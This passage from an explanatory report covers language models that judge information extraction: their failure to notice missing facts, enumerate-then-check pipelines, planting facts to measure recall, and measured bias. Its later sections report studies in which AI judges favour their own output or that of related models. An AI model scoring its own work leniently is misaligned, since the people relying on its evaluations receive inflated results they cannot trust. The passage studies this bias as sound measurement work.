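However, the F1 of 0.34 is due more to these workers than to the task. Only 24% of them passed two simple attention checks. Experts at trivago, the hotel search company where the study took place, reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32, so a judge that disagreed with the workers would often have been right. Workers seem to have marked information as unsupported when they could not find it quickly in a long description.

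GPT-4o still marked far too many errors and often gave nonsensical reasons for them. A third model, o3-mini, marked very few errors, but it was right about the ones it marked. Someone counting errors with GPT-4o would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same summaries from someone using o3-mini.

Agreement between human annotators is therefore a useful ceiling for a judge only if the annotators were careful and human and judge agreement were measured in the same way. Low human agreement can mean that the task is ambiguous, in which case clearer rules would help, or that the annotators were careless, in which case the judge should be compared with more careful ones. The quickest way to find out which is to have an expert review some of the disagreements, as trivago did.

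### Which extractor is better?

A developer choosing between two extractors may not need accurate totals. If the judge is too strict with both to the same degree, both precision scores will be too low, but the better extractor will usually still score higher. In the study of bibliography entries, Rao and Callison-Burch dropped every field the judge had labelled and recalculated the scores from the code's labels alone. The three models stayed in the same order. *AuthTrace* similarly reports that disagreements between judge and annotator did not favour any system.

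Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues (2025) tested rankings of extractors directly in *TextMineX*. Five models extracted triples from reports on landmine clearance in Cambodia. Three judges then ranked the five extractions of each text from best to worst without seeing an answer key. The researchers compared the overall order with the order given by scores against a key, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

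| Judge | Basic prompt | Prompt with explicit criteria | Same prompt, extractions in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o reproduced the order of the five extractors exactly under the best conditions, while neither Llama model came close under any conditions. But five extractors are very few for this kind of test. Swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9, and the top two extractors, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were almost tied at 93.24 and 93.13. The last step in GPT-4o's improvement could therefore be luck.

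The key-based order is not neutral either. To make the key, an annotator filtered triples that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B had extracted, so the key could not include a correct triple that both had missed. These two models came first and second of the five, perhaps because they were the strongest, but the key was bound to favour them. GPT-4o was also ranking its own output against that of the other models. The scores measure how closely the wording matches the key and how many triples have no basis in the text, but not precision or recall in the usual sense.

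A judge can rank extractors correctly overall and still be unreliable on individual texts. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the best of the five extractions for each text and combined its choices. The result scored 83.93 against the key, nine points below Llama 3 70B alone. Zhou and colleagues present this as 90% of the best score and as support for judging without a key, but a developer would have done better to use Llama 3 70B for every text.

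Rankings are most likely to be wrong when the judge makes different errors with different extractors. The splitting problem can cause this. Suppose two extractors both return the same 12 relations between two compounds and six side effects, 8 of them correct. One writes out each relation and the other groups them. If the judge miscounts the grouped version as GPT-4o-mini did, it will give them precisions of 0.67 and 0.83 for the same facts. Converting every extraction to the same format before judging avoids this.

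### Comparing lists of missing facts

None of these studies compares a judge's list of missing facts with a list written by people, although recall in source-based judging depends on the judge's list. Laskar and colleagues asked only for the counts behind precision. Zhang and colleagues had their judge check only triples that the system had already produced, and code identified the empty fields in the bibliography study. The judges of Luxembourgish sentences had to consider missing labels, but they returned a single yes or no, which doesn't show which label they judged to be missing. The study of Ethernet switches reports that the judge flagged symbols such as asterisks as missing when the extractor had copied them correctly, but not how often this happened.

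Agreement on missing facts is likely to be lower than agreement on complete lists, even between people. The two tax experts show why. DeepSeek-V3 found 28 of their issues, so by the first expert's list it missed 19, and by the second's it missed 9. All 9 are among the 19, which gives

F1 = 2 × 9 / (19 + 9) ≈ 0.64

compared with 0.88 for the complete lists. The 28 issues that the extractor found were ones that both experts had listed, and removing them leaves a smaller set in which the 10 disputed issues make up more than half of the longer list. The better the extractor, the more this matters, because what it misses will increasingly be the facts that people themselves disagree about.

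## Can a judge find the facts that are missing?

Researchers can test how well a judge finds missing facts, without needing a human list, by deleting some facts on purpose and counting how many the judge notices. In most of these tests, language models notice deletions far less often than additions. They do better when they first list what the source contains and then look for each item.

### Finding deleted lines

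Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of it deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The remaining lines are identical in both versions, so the task needs no judgement about wording or importance, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do it.

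The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. These models were current in June 2025, and today's would probably score higher.

The gap between finding added lines and finding deleted ones may have lasted better than the scores. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, three models found the insertions with an F1 of nearly 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code changes. Their performance was 56.9% lower on average for deletions. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which made them conspicuous in poems and code. More plausible lines would probably have been harder to find.

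Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw information from other parts of a text. Attention can only point to words that are there, and a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy. When the researchers put a marker at each gap, performance rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker would help any reader by showing where to look. Markers also can't help grade an extraction, because whoever places them must already know what is missing.

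Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences, perhaps because a run of deleted lines is easier to spot than a single one. If the same is true of facts, a judge will overlook a larger share of a good extractor's omissions than of a poor one's.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

A missing fact is harder to find than a deleted line because it could be worded in many ways. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes, using the transcript of the consultation as the source. They repaired 112 notes until each contained its required facts, then made 495 flawed copies with one error each. They left a fact out of 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

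The judge, a GPT model, read the transcript with one note at a time, so it never saw a flawed note beside its complete version. The researchers compared the two verdicts afterwards. In the table, 0.5 means the judge rated the flawed note lower no more often than chance, and 1 means it always did. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note as flawed.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Missing facts | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Complete notes flagged |
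|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
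| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Half of these judges only had to check whether the transcript supports the note, so they predictably overlooked omissions. But the four that also had to check for missing information did only slightly better, at 0.54 to 0.63.

The first two result columns also make the judges look better than they would in practice, where there is no complete version to compare with. On single notes, the judge in the last row flagged 8.3% of those with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also almost a third of the complete ones.

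A judge of triples must name the missing fact, which none of these eight judges had to do. The closest the study comes is a judge with a longer prompt and eight worked examples that was also asked to list critical omissions in its own words. It listed at least one for 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact and for 0.9% of the complete notes. Only 151 of the 293 missing facts were critical, but even if all its detections were critical facts, it caught fewer than one in five of them. A source-based judge that overlooked missing triples at that rate would report a recall far above the true one.

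How well a judge finds missing facts depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving a single score for support and completeness, flagged about 20% of the notes with a missing fact and only 2% of the complete ones. It still detected added or altered facts (0.96) much better than missing ones (0.68).

### Why changing the prompt helped so little

A judge that scores notes needs a cut-off, and it flags any note that scores below it. Suppose the judge gives 8 out of 10 to half the complete notes and 9 to the other half, and scores incomplete notes the same way. Flagging everything below 9 then flags half the incomplete notes and half the complete ones. A prompt that makes the judge stricter lowers all its scores, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off. The judge flags more of both kinds of note because it still can't tell them apart.

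Most of the changes that Fox and colleagues tried moved detection and false alarms in the same direction. Adding completeness to the yes/no judge's instructions raised its detection of omissions from 9.6% to 40.3% and its false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates. Asking eight times and averaging the answers improved the comparison of flawed and complete notes by only 0.036. Averaging reduces random variation between answers, but it can't help much if every answer misses the same omission.

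One change of wording did help a judge that the researchers' company uses in its own product. Its prompt included an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting that instruction made no useful difference. Adding an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Asking for missing facts explicitly is therefore worthwhile, even though this judge still missed about three quarters of them.

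The researchers also used GEPA, a program that has a language model rewrite a prompt after reading about the mistakes made with it. For the judge in the last row of the table, the rewritten prompt improved the comparison by only 0.004 on consultations not used in the search.

All these judges answered without reasoning first, in at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). When the researchers allowed one of them a large amount of reasoning, its result for missing facts rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of 131 pairs. Its results for added or altered facts also improved and remained much better than its result for missing facts.

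### Judging an item and listing a set

A model can decide whether a given item belongs to a set more easily than it can list the whole set. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with lists of 15 English words and rules such as "contains a double letter". In one version of the task, the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that fit the rule.

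| Model | Reasoning | F1 when judging each word | F1 when listing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | no | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.1 | yes | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | yes | 0.999 | 0.964 |

Listing the right words takes the same knowledge as judging each word separately, and the model sees all 15 words either way. Part of the difficulty is writing the list, because the model has to copy the right words and decide when to stop. When a medium-sized Qwen model instead filled in a form with an entry for every word, its F1 rose from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below the 0.761 it reached when judging each word separately.

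Reasoning almost closed the gap for both of the stronger models. Chen and colleagues limit this conclusion to sets defined by a compact rule, because a model can apply such a rule to one word after another. Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to write tests that accept every correct solution to a programming problem. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the model's score for judging solutions, but did not improve GPT-5.1's F1.

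Listing the facts in a text probably falls between these two tasks. A model can go through the text sentence by sentence, as it would a word list, but it has no rule as simple as "contains a double letter" for deciding which facts belong. Reasoning will therefore probably help a judge list missing facts, but it may not help as much as it did with the word list.

Chen and colleagues also used models as reviewers, a task closer to grading an extraction. Each reviewer received a list of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and had to correct it. The researchers had added two wrong words to some lists and removed two correct words from others.

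| Reviewer | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also suggested far more words for lists with none missing. Some of those suggestions may have been right, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms. The model also had to recall missing synonyms from memory, while a judge of triples can read the source, so a judge would probably do better on triples than these rates suggest.

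A second test removed that difficulty by giving GPT-5.1 a 15-word list and a rule. The model found 94.3% of the wrong words and 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also suggested a removal for 64.0% of the correct lists and an addition for 54.4% of them. When Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, the result is clearly above zero for wrong words (0.30), but for missing words it is 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

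The subtraction is rather harsh on the model, because a missing word counted as found only if the model named that exact word, while any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. The raw figures are still worrying for anyone measuring recall. A judge like this would overlook a third of the missing facts and report omissions that don't exist in half of the complete extractions.

### Do people notice omissions?

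People also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues collected published figures on this rather than testing people themselves. In one study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

Other studies found higher rates. Clinicians who could also read the source caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92%, but their task may have been easier because a missing word often leaves an obviously broken sentence. The tasks in these studies differ too much to show whether a judge is better or worse than a person. The studies do suggest that a single human reader is not a safe standard for missing facts, and that an experiment with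 known deletions is a better test of a judge.

### Enumerate-then-check

If models are good at judging given items, a judge can turn the search for missing facts into a series of such judgements. This is enumerate-then-check:

1. A model reads only the source and lists the facts that the extraction should contain. It must not see the extraction, which could influence what it lists.
2. Optionally, a second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts from the list and grades the importance of the rest.
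3. The judge goes through the list and decides whether the extraction contains each fact.
4. Code counts the verdicts.

For the Curie passage, the first step should produce six facts. The judge would find four among the extractor's triples and mark Pierre Curie's and Henri Becquerel's Nobel Prizes as absent. Recall is the share of listed facts that the judge finds, as in Jafari and colleagues' method for long answers.

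For triples, two prompts could replace the second part of the judge prompt given earlier:

```
PROMPT 1: LIST THE FACTS
You will receive a SOURCE TEXT and SCOPE RULES.
Go through the source sentence by sentence. List every fact
that the scope rules include. For each one, give:
- id: a number
- fact: subject, relation, object
- quote: the exact words of the source that state it

PROMPT 2: CHECK THE FACTS
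You will receive numbered FACTS and numbered TRIPLES.
For every fact, in order, give:
- id: the number of the fact
- triples: the numbers of the triples that express it, if any
- verdict: "present", "partial" or "absent"
Accept different wording if the meaning is the same.
Do not add, remove or correct any facts.
```

The model can also miss facts in the first step, when it lists the facts in the source, but there it can work one sentence at a time without comparing two texts. The clinical study suggests that this works. The model's lists included nearly every fact that people had listed, although that result leaves out 3 of 30 consultations whose lists failed a quality check. If a fact is missing from both the list and the extraction, recall will still be too high.

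### How well it worked on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline with all these steps. It listed about 39 facts per consultation and kept about 38 after the audit. The pipeline flagged a note if it found any critical fact missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It caught 39.7% of the notes that lacked a critical fact.

A single prompt caught more of the notes with a missing fact. GEPA had earlier produced this prompt, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The judge could not do this in 1,024 tokens without reasoning, and the prompt performed poorly. With reasoning, a limit of 12,000 tokens, and the majority verdict of three runs, the same prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

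That is a large improvement on the best of the eight simple judges, but the better method still missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. It also returns only a score, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

The researchers also tested which part of the procedure helps. On the 131 pairs with a missing fact, they gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score.

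| Judge's task | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Give one score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Give one score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Give a verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 | not reported |

Showing the judge the list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounts for the rest. The list with reasoning still scored lower than separate verdicts without reasoning. A prompt that shows the judge the list but asks only how complete the extraction is would lose much of this improvement.

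The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because the researchers used a similar procedure to decide which facts each note should contain. They also designed the pipeline themselves and build evaluation tools commercially. However, a cruder version with different prompts did equally well on the same pairs (0.801). A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This is useful support but not independent, because the physician was one of the authors.

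### Flagging documents and measuring recall

Enumerate-then-check may be better at estimating recall than its rates for flagging flawed notes suggest. The pipeline found an average of 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with a missing fact. Removing one fact out of 38 should lower recall by about 2.6 points, so the measured drop of 2.4 points is nearly right on average, though it is too small to identify individual flawed notes reliably.

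The close match may be partly luck. Some deletions could have removed more than one listed fact, and others left a trace that the judge may have accepted. Still, the match suggests that averages over many documents can be informative even when verdicts on single documents are not.

The 95.3% for complete notes shows the opposite error. The notes contained all their required facts, but the pipeline lists facts independently and judged some of them absent or only partly present. A simpler version without the audit found at least one fact absent in 72.3% of the complete notes. With 39 facts to check, wrongly judging about 3% of them absent would be enough to produce that rate, if the errors are independent. Measured recall would then be about 3 points too low, a much smaller error than overlooking most of the missing facts.

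### Costs and remaining failures

The full pipeline cost $0.45 per note, and the audit accounted for 71% of that. The version without the audit cost $0.094, the single prompt with reasoning $0.046, and the cheapest simple judge $0.004. The pipeline only has to list and audit the facts once per source, so when several notes shared a list, it cost $0.14 per note with the audit and $0.028 without it. A developer who grades many versions of an extractor on the same documents would save in the same way.

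Enumerate-then-check can't replace the check for wrong facts, so the judge still has to compare every extracted triple with the source to measure precision. A false statement doesn't remove any listed fact, so it needn't lower the score. When the pipeline's score was used to separate notes with added or altered facts from complete ones, the result was only 0.661, worse than for all eight simple judges. In the Curie example, the procedure would not detect that (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) lacks support.

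Both methods almost always missed a removed fact when the note restated it elsewhere. In 57 of the 293 notes with a missing fact, the researchers had removed the fact's main statement but left a restatement. For example, they might have removed an examination finding from the examination section while the diagnosis still mentioned it. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The remaining statement was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it.

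This probably matters less for triples. A database usually needs a fact only once, so if another triple states it, the fact isn't missing. Incomplete facts, such as (Pierre Curie, won, Nobel Prize) without the field of physics, are a more likely problem. The single prompt flagged 53.3% of the notes from which a fact had disappeared entirely, but only 27.9% of those in which a fragment of it remained. A "partial" verdict lets a developer count incomplete facts separately.

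The results also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues used 261 notes written by commercial AI scribes and kept the rules for flagging a note the same. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes, and the other 174 had no confirmed error of any kind.

| Method | Detection, artificial deletions | False alarms, artificial deletions | Detection, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
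|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes lack more facts than a note with one deletion, so both methods had more to find. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier audit had missed. The false-alarm rate from artificial deletions is therefore a poor guide to real documents. When the pipeline flagged one of the 87 notes, it identified the confirmed missing fact about three quarters of the time, based on a rough comparison of the wording. A developer should check some of the judge's reports by hand before relying on them.

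### Planting facts in the source

An extractor's recall can also be measured without asking a judge what is missing, by adding invented items to the source and counting how many of them the extractor returns. Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Assessing the quality of information extraction* and call the resulting score MINEA.

A language model first writes short paragraphs that fit the document's topic, each introducing a new entity such as a person, product or event. It also gives each entity a name, description and keywords. A program inserts the paragraphs at random places until they make up 10% to 30% of the text. The extractor then processes the whole document. Because the planted entities are known, the share of them that appears in the output directly measures recall for those entities.

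In business documents from the healthcare industry, the extractor found 78.0% of 695 planted entities, ranging from 63.6% for medical conditions to 94.2% for legislation. The method also showed differences between three older OpenAI models when each made fewer passes over the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo found 44.9%, GPT-4 Turbo 59.4% and GPT-4o 71.7%.

This method still needs a way to decide whether an extracted entity matches a planted one. For projects, requiring an identical name gave a score of 17.0%, while searching for the name anywhere in the output gave 70.2%. For "insights", which have no natural name, a language model recognised 74.7%, while requiring identical names gave only 17.6%. Seitl and colleagues try several rules and report the highest result for each type of entity, which tends to inflate the scores. But matching is the kind of narrow question that judges with an answer key answer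 fairly well, and the judge no longer has to search for omissions.

Planted facts may be easier to extract than real ones. Each planted paragraph is about a single entity and makes sense on its own, whereas a real document may mention a fact in passing or spread it over several sentences. Seitl and colleagues planted entities and counted them as found even if the extractor gave them the wrong type. A triple must also have the right relation, so recall for triples could be considerably lower.

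To adapt the method, a developer could insert sentences that express known triples in the style of the document. For a biography of Marie Curie, one might be "Jeanne Morel, a chemist from Lyon, joined the laboratory in 1904." Because the name is invented, the extractor can't supply the fact from its training data. Some sentences should state several facts, or use "she" or "the laboratory" to refer to someone or something mentioned earlier, because real texts do this and it makes extraction harder.

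Planted facts can also test the judge. Suppose a developer plants 100 facts and the extractor misses 22. If a source-based judge lists 8 of those 22, its detection rate for missing facts is 8/22, or 36%. The developer can get more cases by deleting correct triples from a finished extraction and asking the judge what is missing. This is easier with triples than with clinical notes. Fox and colleagues discarded 44% of their attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. A program can avoid these problems by removing a triple and its duplicates, though it should also remove any other triple that implies the same fact.

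Deleting triples at random would probably make the judge look better than it is. Extractors are more likely to miss implied or scattered facts than obvious ones, and a judge probably overlooks those more often too. A more realistic test would delete the kinds of facts that the extractor has missed before, and only one or two from each document if the extractor usually misses that few.

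## Does a judge favour extractions made by itself or by similar models?

Some judges favour their own output and others underrate it. Most of the evidence comes from judges comparing or scoring written answers rather than checking facts against a source. The few tests closer to extraction have mixed results, and several find little or no bias. But even an unbiased judge can inflate recall if it resembles the extractor, because it may overlook the same facts.

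### Bias or better output?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Suppose a model's extractions have a true precision of 0.95 and a rival's have 0.85. If the model reports those figures as judge, it rates itself ten points higher without bias. If both have a true precision of 0.85 and it reports 0.90 for itself and 0.85 for the rival, it shows self-preference. If it reports 0.90 for both, it is too lenient but shows no self-preference.

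Early studies often did not separate these cases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Later researchers objected that a model may choose its own text because that text is better. They needed a separate measure of quality to rule that out.

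### Comparing a judge with reference judges

In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge compares its own answers with another model's, and three other models vote on the same pairs as reference judges. The DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the reference judges prefer that answer.

For example, the reference judges awarded Qwen2.5-72B 54.5% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen awarded itself 52.3%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, even though it awarded itself more than the 50.0% that Llama gave it. Llama awarded itself the other 50.0%, compared with 45.5% from the reference judges, so its score is +4.5.

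Small models scored much higher, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version at 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a weak judge can get a high score without preferring its own output. A model that picked winners at random would choose itself in about 50% of its comparisons. If the reference judges chose it in only 8%, its DBG score would be 42 points. A score of about 2 points from 500 comparisons could be due to chance.

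Poor judging may also explain much of the bias that other studies report. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Roytburg and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that were about equally good. Two reference judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model compared its own answer with an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time. A model counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times.

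A model might consistently choose one answer because of the answer's style, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore measured how often each model consistently chose a designated answer when other models had written both, and subtracted that rate.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer by another model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
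| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine underrated themselves and three showed almost no difference. These results depend on the two reference judges, whose scores correlated at only 0.66. If those judges overrated Claude's answers, for instance, Claude would appear to underrate itself.

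A model's name does not reliably show whether it will overrate or underrate its own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself but its successor in the table did not, and that Llama 3 8B underrated itself.

### Telling the judge who made the output

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. This is closer to extraction than judging essays is, because the models differ only in what they select.

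Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that hardly distinguished between selections, because at least 81% of their ratings for every quality fell on two neighbouring scores. Average self-preference was then practically zero, at 0.003 points.

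All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. For each judge, the researchers paired selections that it had scored about equally, then described each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

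These ratings were of qualities such as originality, and such ratings are easier to influence than a decision about whether a source supports a triple. Still, a judge can check an extraction without information about who made it, so there is no reason to include that information in the prompt.

### Models from the same family

A judge can also favour models from the same family, meaning related models from one developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a family's answers won more often when the judge came from that family. The test covered four families and used 9,312 pairwise judgements, none of which involved a judge's own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

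| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

All four model families did better with a related judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Looking at one judge at a time would have hidden this. For example, the Yi judge awarded Yi about half of the comparisons, which would seem neutral if the other judges had not awarded Yi only 42%.

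Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. On average, the judges assigned about twice the probability to each token in text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof of the cause. Their judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of the pairs.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in image captions. When 12 models scored their own and one another's captions, with human captions available for reference, every model favoured its own, and some related models favoured each other's. The researchers suggest that reused components and overlapping training data may be responsible.

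A developer with two extractors can run a small version of this test. Suppose judge A gives a precision of 0.90 to the extractor from its own family and 0.85 to the one from judge B's family. Judge B gives them 0.86 and 0.87. The first extractor leads by 5 points under judge A and trails by 1 under judge B, so the choice of judge changes the comparison by 6 points. That is a reason to check some triples by hand, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

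### Checking one item at a time

Checking triples is more like marking a list of requirements than choosing the better of two essays. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that give a yes-or-no verdict on each requirement. For requirements that an output fails, they calculated

ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own output / share wrongly passed in unrelated models' output

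A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For triples, the equivalent would be the share of wrong facts that the judge accepts.

The researchers used three sets of requirements. The first contains instructions such as "no commas", and the second requires code to pass a given test. A program can check both. The third contains medical criteria written by people, for which the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the correct answer.

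| Judge | Instructions | Code tests | Medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Checking instructions is probably the closest task to checking a triple, because the evidence is in the text the judge reads. Only two of the 12 judges tested showed a statistically significant bias on instructions, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

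GPT-5's ratio for code is very large, though 97% of its verdicts on code were right. Favouritism may not be the only cause, because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when checking it. Pombal and colleagues also found evidence for self-recognition. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio on code was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

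A moderate ratio would have little effect on measured precision. Suppose an extractor returns 100 triples, 20 of them wrong, and the judge accepts every correct triple. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, measured precision is 0.84. With a ratio of 1.3, it would accept 26% of the wrong triples in its own extraction, and measured precision would be 0.852. True precision is 0.80, so the judge's general leniency adds 0.04 to the measurement, and its self-preference adds a further 0.012.

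### Tests closer to extraction

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, found self-preference in judging triples. Their system uses Qwen2.5-7B to fill gaps in a knowledge graph with triples from text. Qwen2.5-7B was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3 when judging whether the text supported the system's own triples, but not when judging a rival system's triples. The comparison is only between two models, so it doesn't show how many of the disputed triples the text supported. Kang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for their main results to avoid self-preference.

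Two other studies found less favouritism. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge causal relations inferred by several models, including the related DeepSeek-R1. It scored outputs about 0.12 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, but the gap was nearly the same for every model family, which suggests that the judge was lenient in general, with no detectable family bias. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), in which models answer questions from a passage, found a relatively small self-preference and an even smaller preference for related models.

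All three studies test whether a judge accepts what a model has returned, which affects precision. Recall can go wrong in a different way.

### When the judge and the extractor overlook the same facts

Suppose a source contains 100 facts and an extractor finds 80 of them, with no wrong facts. True recall is 0.80, but the estimate from source-based judging depends on how many of the 20 missing facts the judge lists.

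| Judge | Missing facts listed, out of 20 | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every missing fact | 20 | 80/100 = 0.800 |
| Unrelated to the extractor | 10 | 80/90 = 0.889 |
| Similar to the extractor | 5 | 80/85 = 0.941 |
| Overlooks exactly the same facts | 0 | 80/80 = 1.000 |

A judge similar to the extractor may skip the same footnotes, or treat the same implied fact as too uncertain to list. It then detects a smaller share of this extractor's missing facts than of other extractors', which raises this extractor's measured recall even if the judge has no preference for its output.

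This can rank the wrong extractor first. Suppose a second extractor, unrelated to the judge, finds 85 of the 100 facts. If the judge lists half of the 15 missing facts, measured recall is 85/92.5 = 0.919. The first extractor, which is similar to the judge, finds fewer facts but scores 0.941.

Shared mistakes can also raise the measured precision. If Pierre Curie's birthplace was in both models' training data, the extractor may add it and the judge may accept it, even though the passage doesn't mention it.

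### How often do models share errors?

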